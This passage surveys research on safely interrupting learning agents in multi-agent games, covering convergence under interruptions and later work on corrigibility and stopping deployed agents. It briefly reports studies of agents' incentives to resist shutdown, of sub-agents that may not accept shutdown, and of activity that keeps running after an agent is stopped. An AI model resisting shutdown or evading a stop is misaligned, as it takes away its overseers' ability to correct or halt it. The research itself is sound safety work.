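The definition also allows interruptions to change how often agents visit each state and update each entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour one equilibrium over another. In the prisoner's dilemma with memory, for example, learning can end at either "always defect" or grim trigger. If an operator keeps forcing one player to defect, the players will rarely be in the state that follows mutual cooperation, so they will update their values for that state less often than their other values, even if they discard the forced rounds. Each update is unbiased, but the chance of ending at grim trigger may change.

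### Does the original guarantee return when learning has only one limit?

If learning can converge to only one outcome, changes in visit frequencies should affect how long it takes but not the outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not prove such a result. The rest of this argument is an inference from convergence theorems for learners without interruptions.

Minimax-Q in two-player zero-sum Markov games is the clearest case. Its update operator does not depend on either player's policy, so interruptions cannot move its fixed point. If both players still try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink suitably, the convergence proof should apply unchanged. The learner would then find the strategy that guarantees the minimax value once interruptions stop. This closely matches the original single-agent property, with the minimax value in place of the optimum.

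Independent softmax learners in a repeated zero-sum matrix game should also keep their guarantee if they discard interrupted rounds. The game has only one state, so a discarded round has no effect on later rounds. If the step sizes depend only on the number of rounds kept, the kept rounds have the same probability distribution as uninterrupted play. Leslie and Collins's learners would therefore still converge to the game's quantal response equilibrium, which is unique at any positive temperatures. In a repeated matrix game with several equilibria, the same reasoning implies that interruptions would not change the probability of reaching each one.

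This requires infinitely many uninterrupted rounds, which may arrive extremely slowly. Suppose two operators press their buttons in every round, and each button independently fails with probability 1/√n in round n. Both fail with probability 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the players get infinitely many uninterrupted rounds, but they can expect only about 14 in the first million.

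The outcome is less certain in zero-sum games with states. Their equilibrium values are unique, and the steps that remain have the correct rewards and transition probabilities, so Sayin and colleagues' decentralized Q-learning could plausibly still find those values. However, their proof assumes that the players learn from every step, and interruptions could disrupt the separation between the algorithm's fast and slow updates.

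### Later work and deployed agents

The closest later work on several agents concerns incentives rather than learning. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two agents that can each act directly or let a human choose for them. The paper calls the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defer to the human. The agents are unsure which game they are playing and how rational the human is. When they were also unsure whether their interests conflicted, an agent sometimes deferred more as the human became less rational, the opposite of what one might expect. The paper finds the agents' strategies by calculating equilibria and leaves the effect of learning to future work.

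Recent sources on deployed agents treat interruptibility more broadly, as the ability to stop or redirect a running system. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how well web agents adapt when a user changes the instructions mid-task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that techniques like Orseau and Armstrong's remove some incentives to resist shutdown but do not ensure that an agent is honest or that any sub-agents it creates will accept shutdown. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. He warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.
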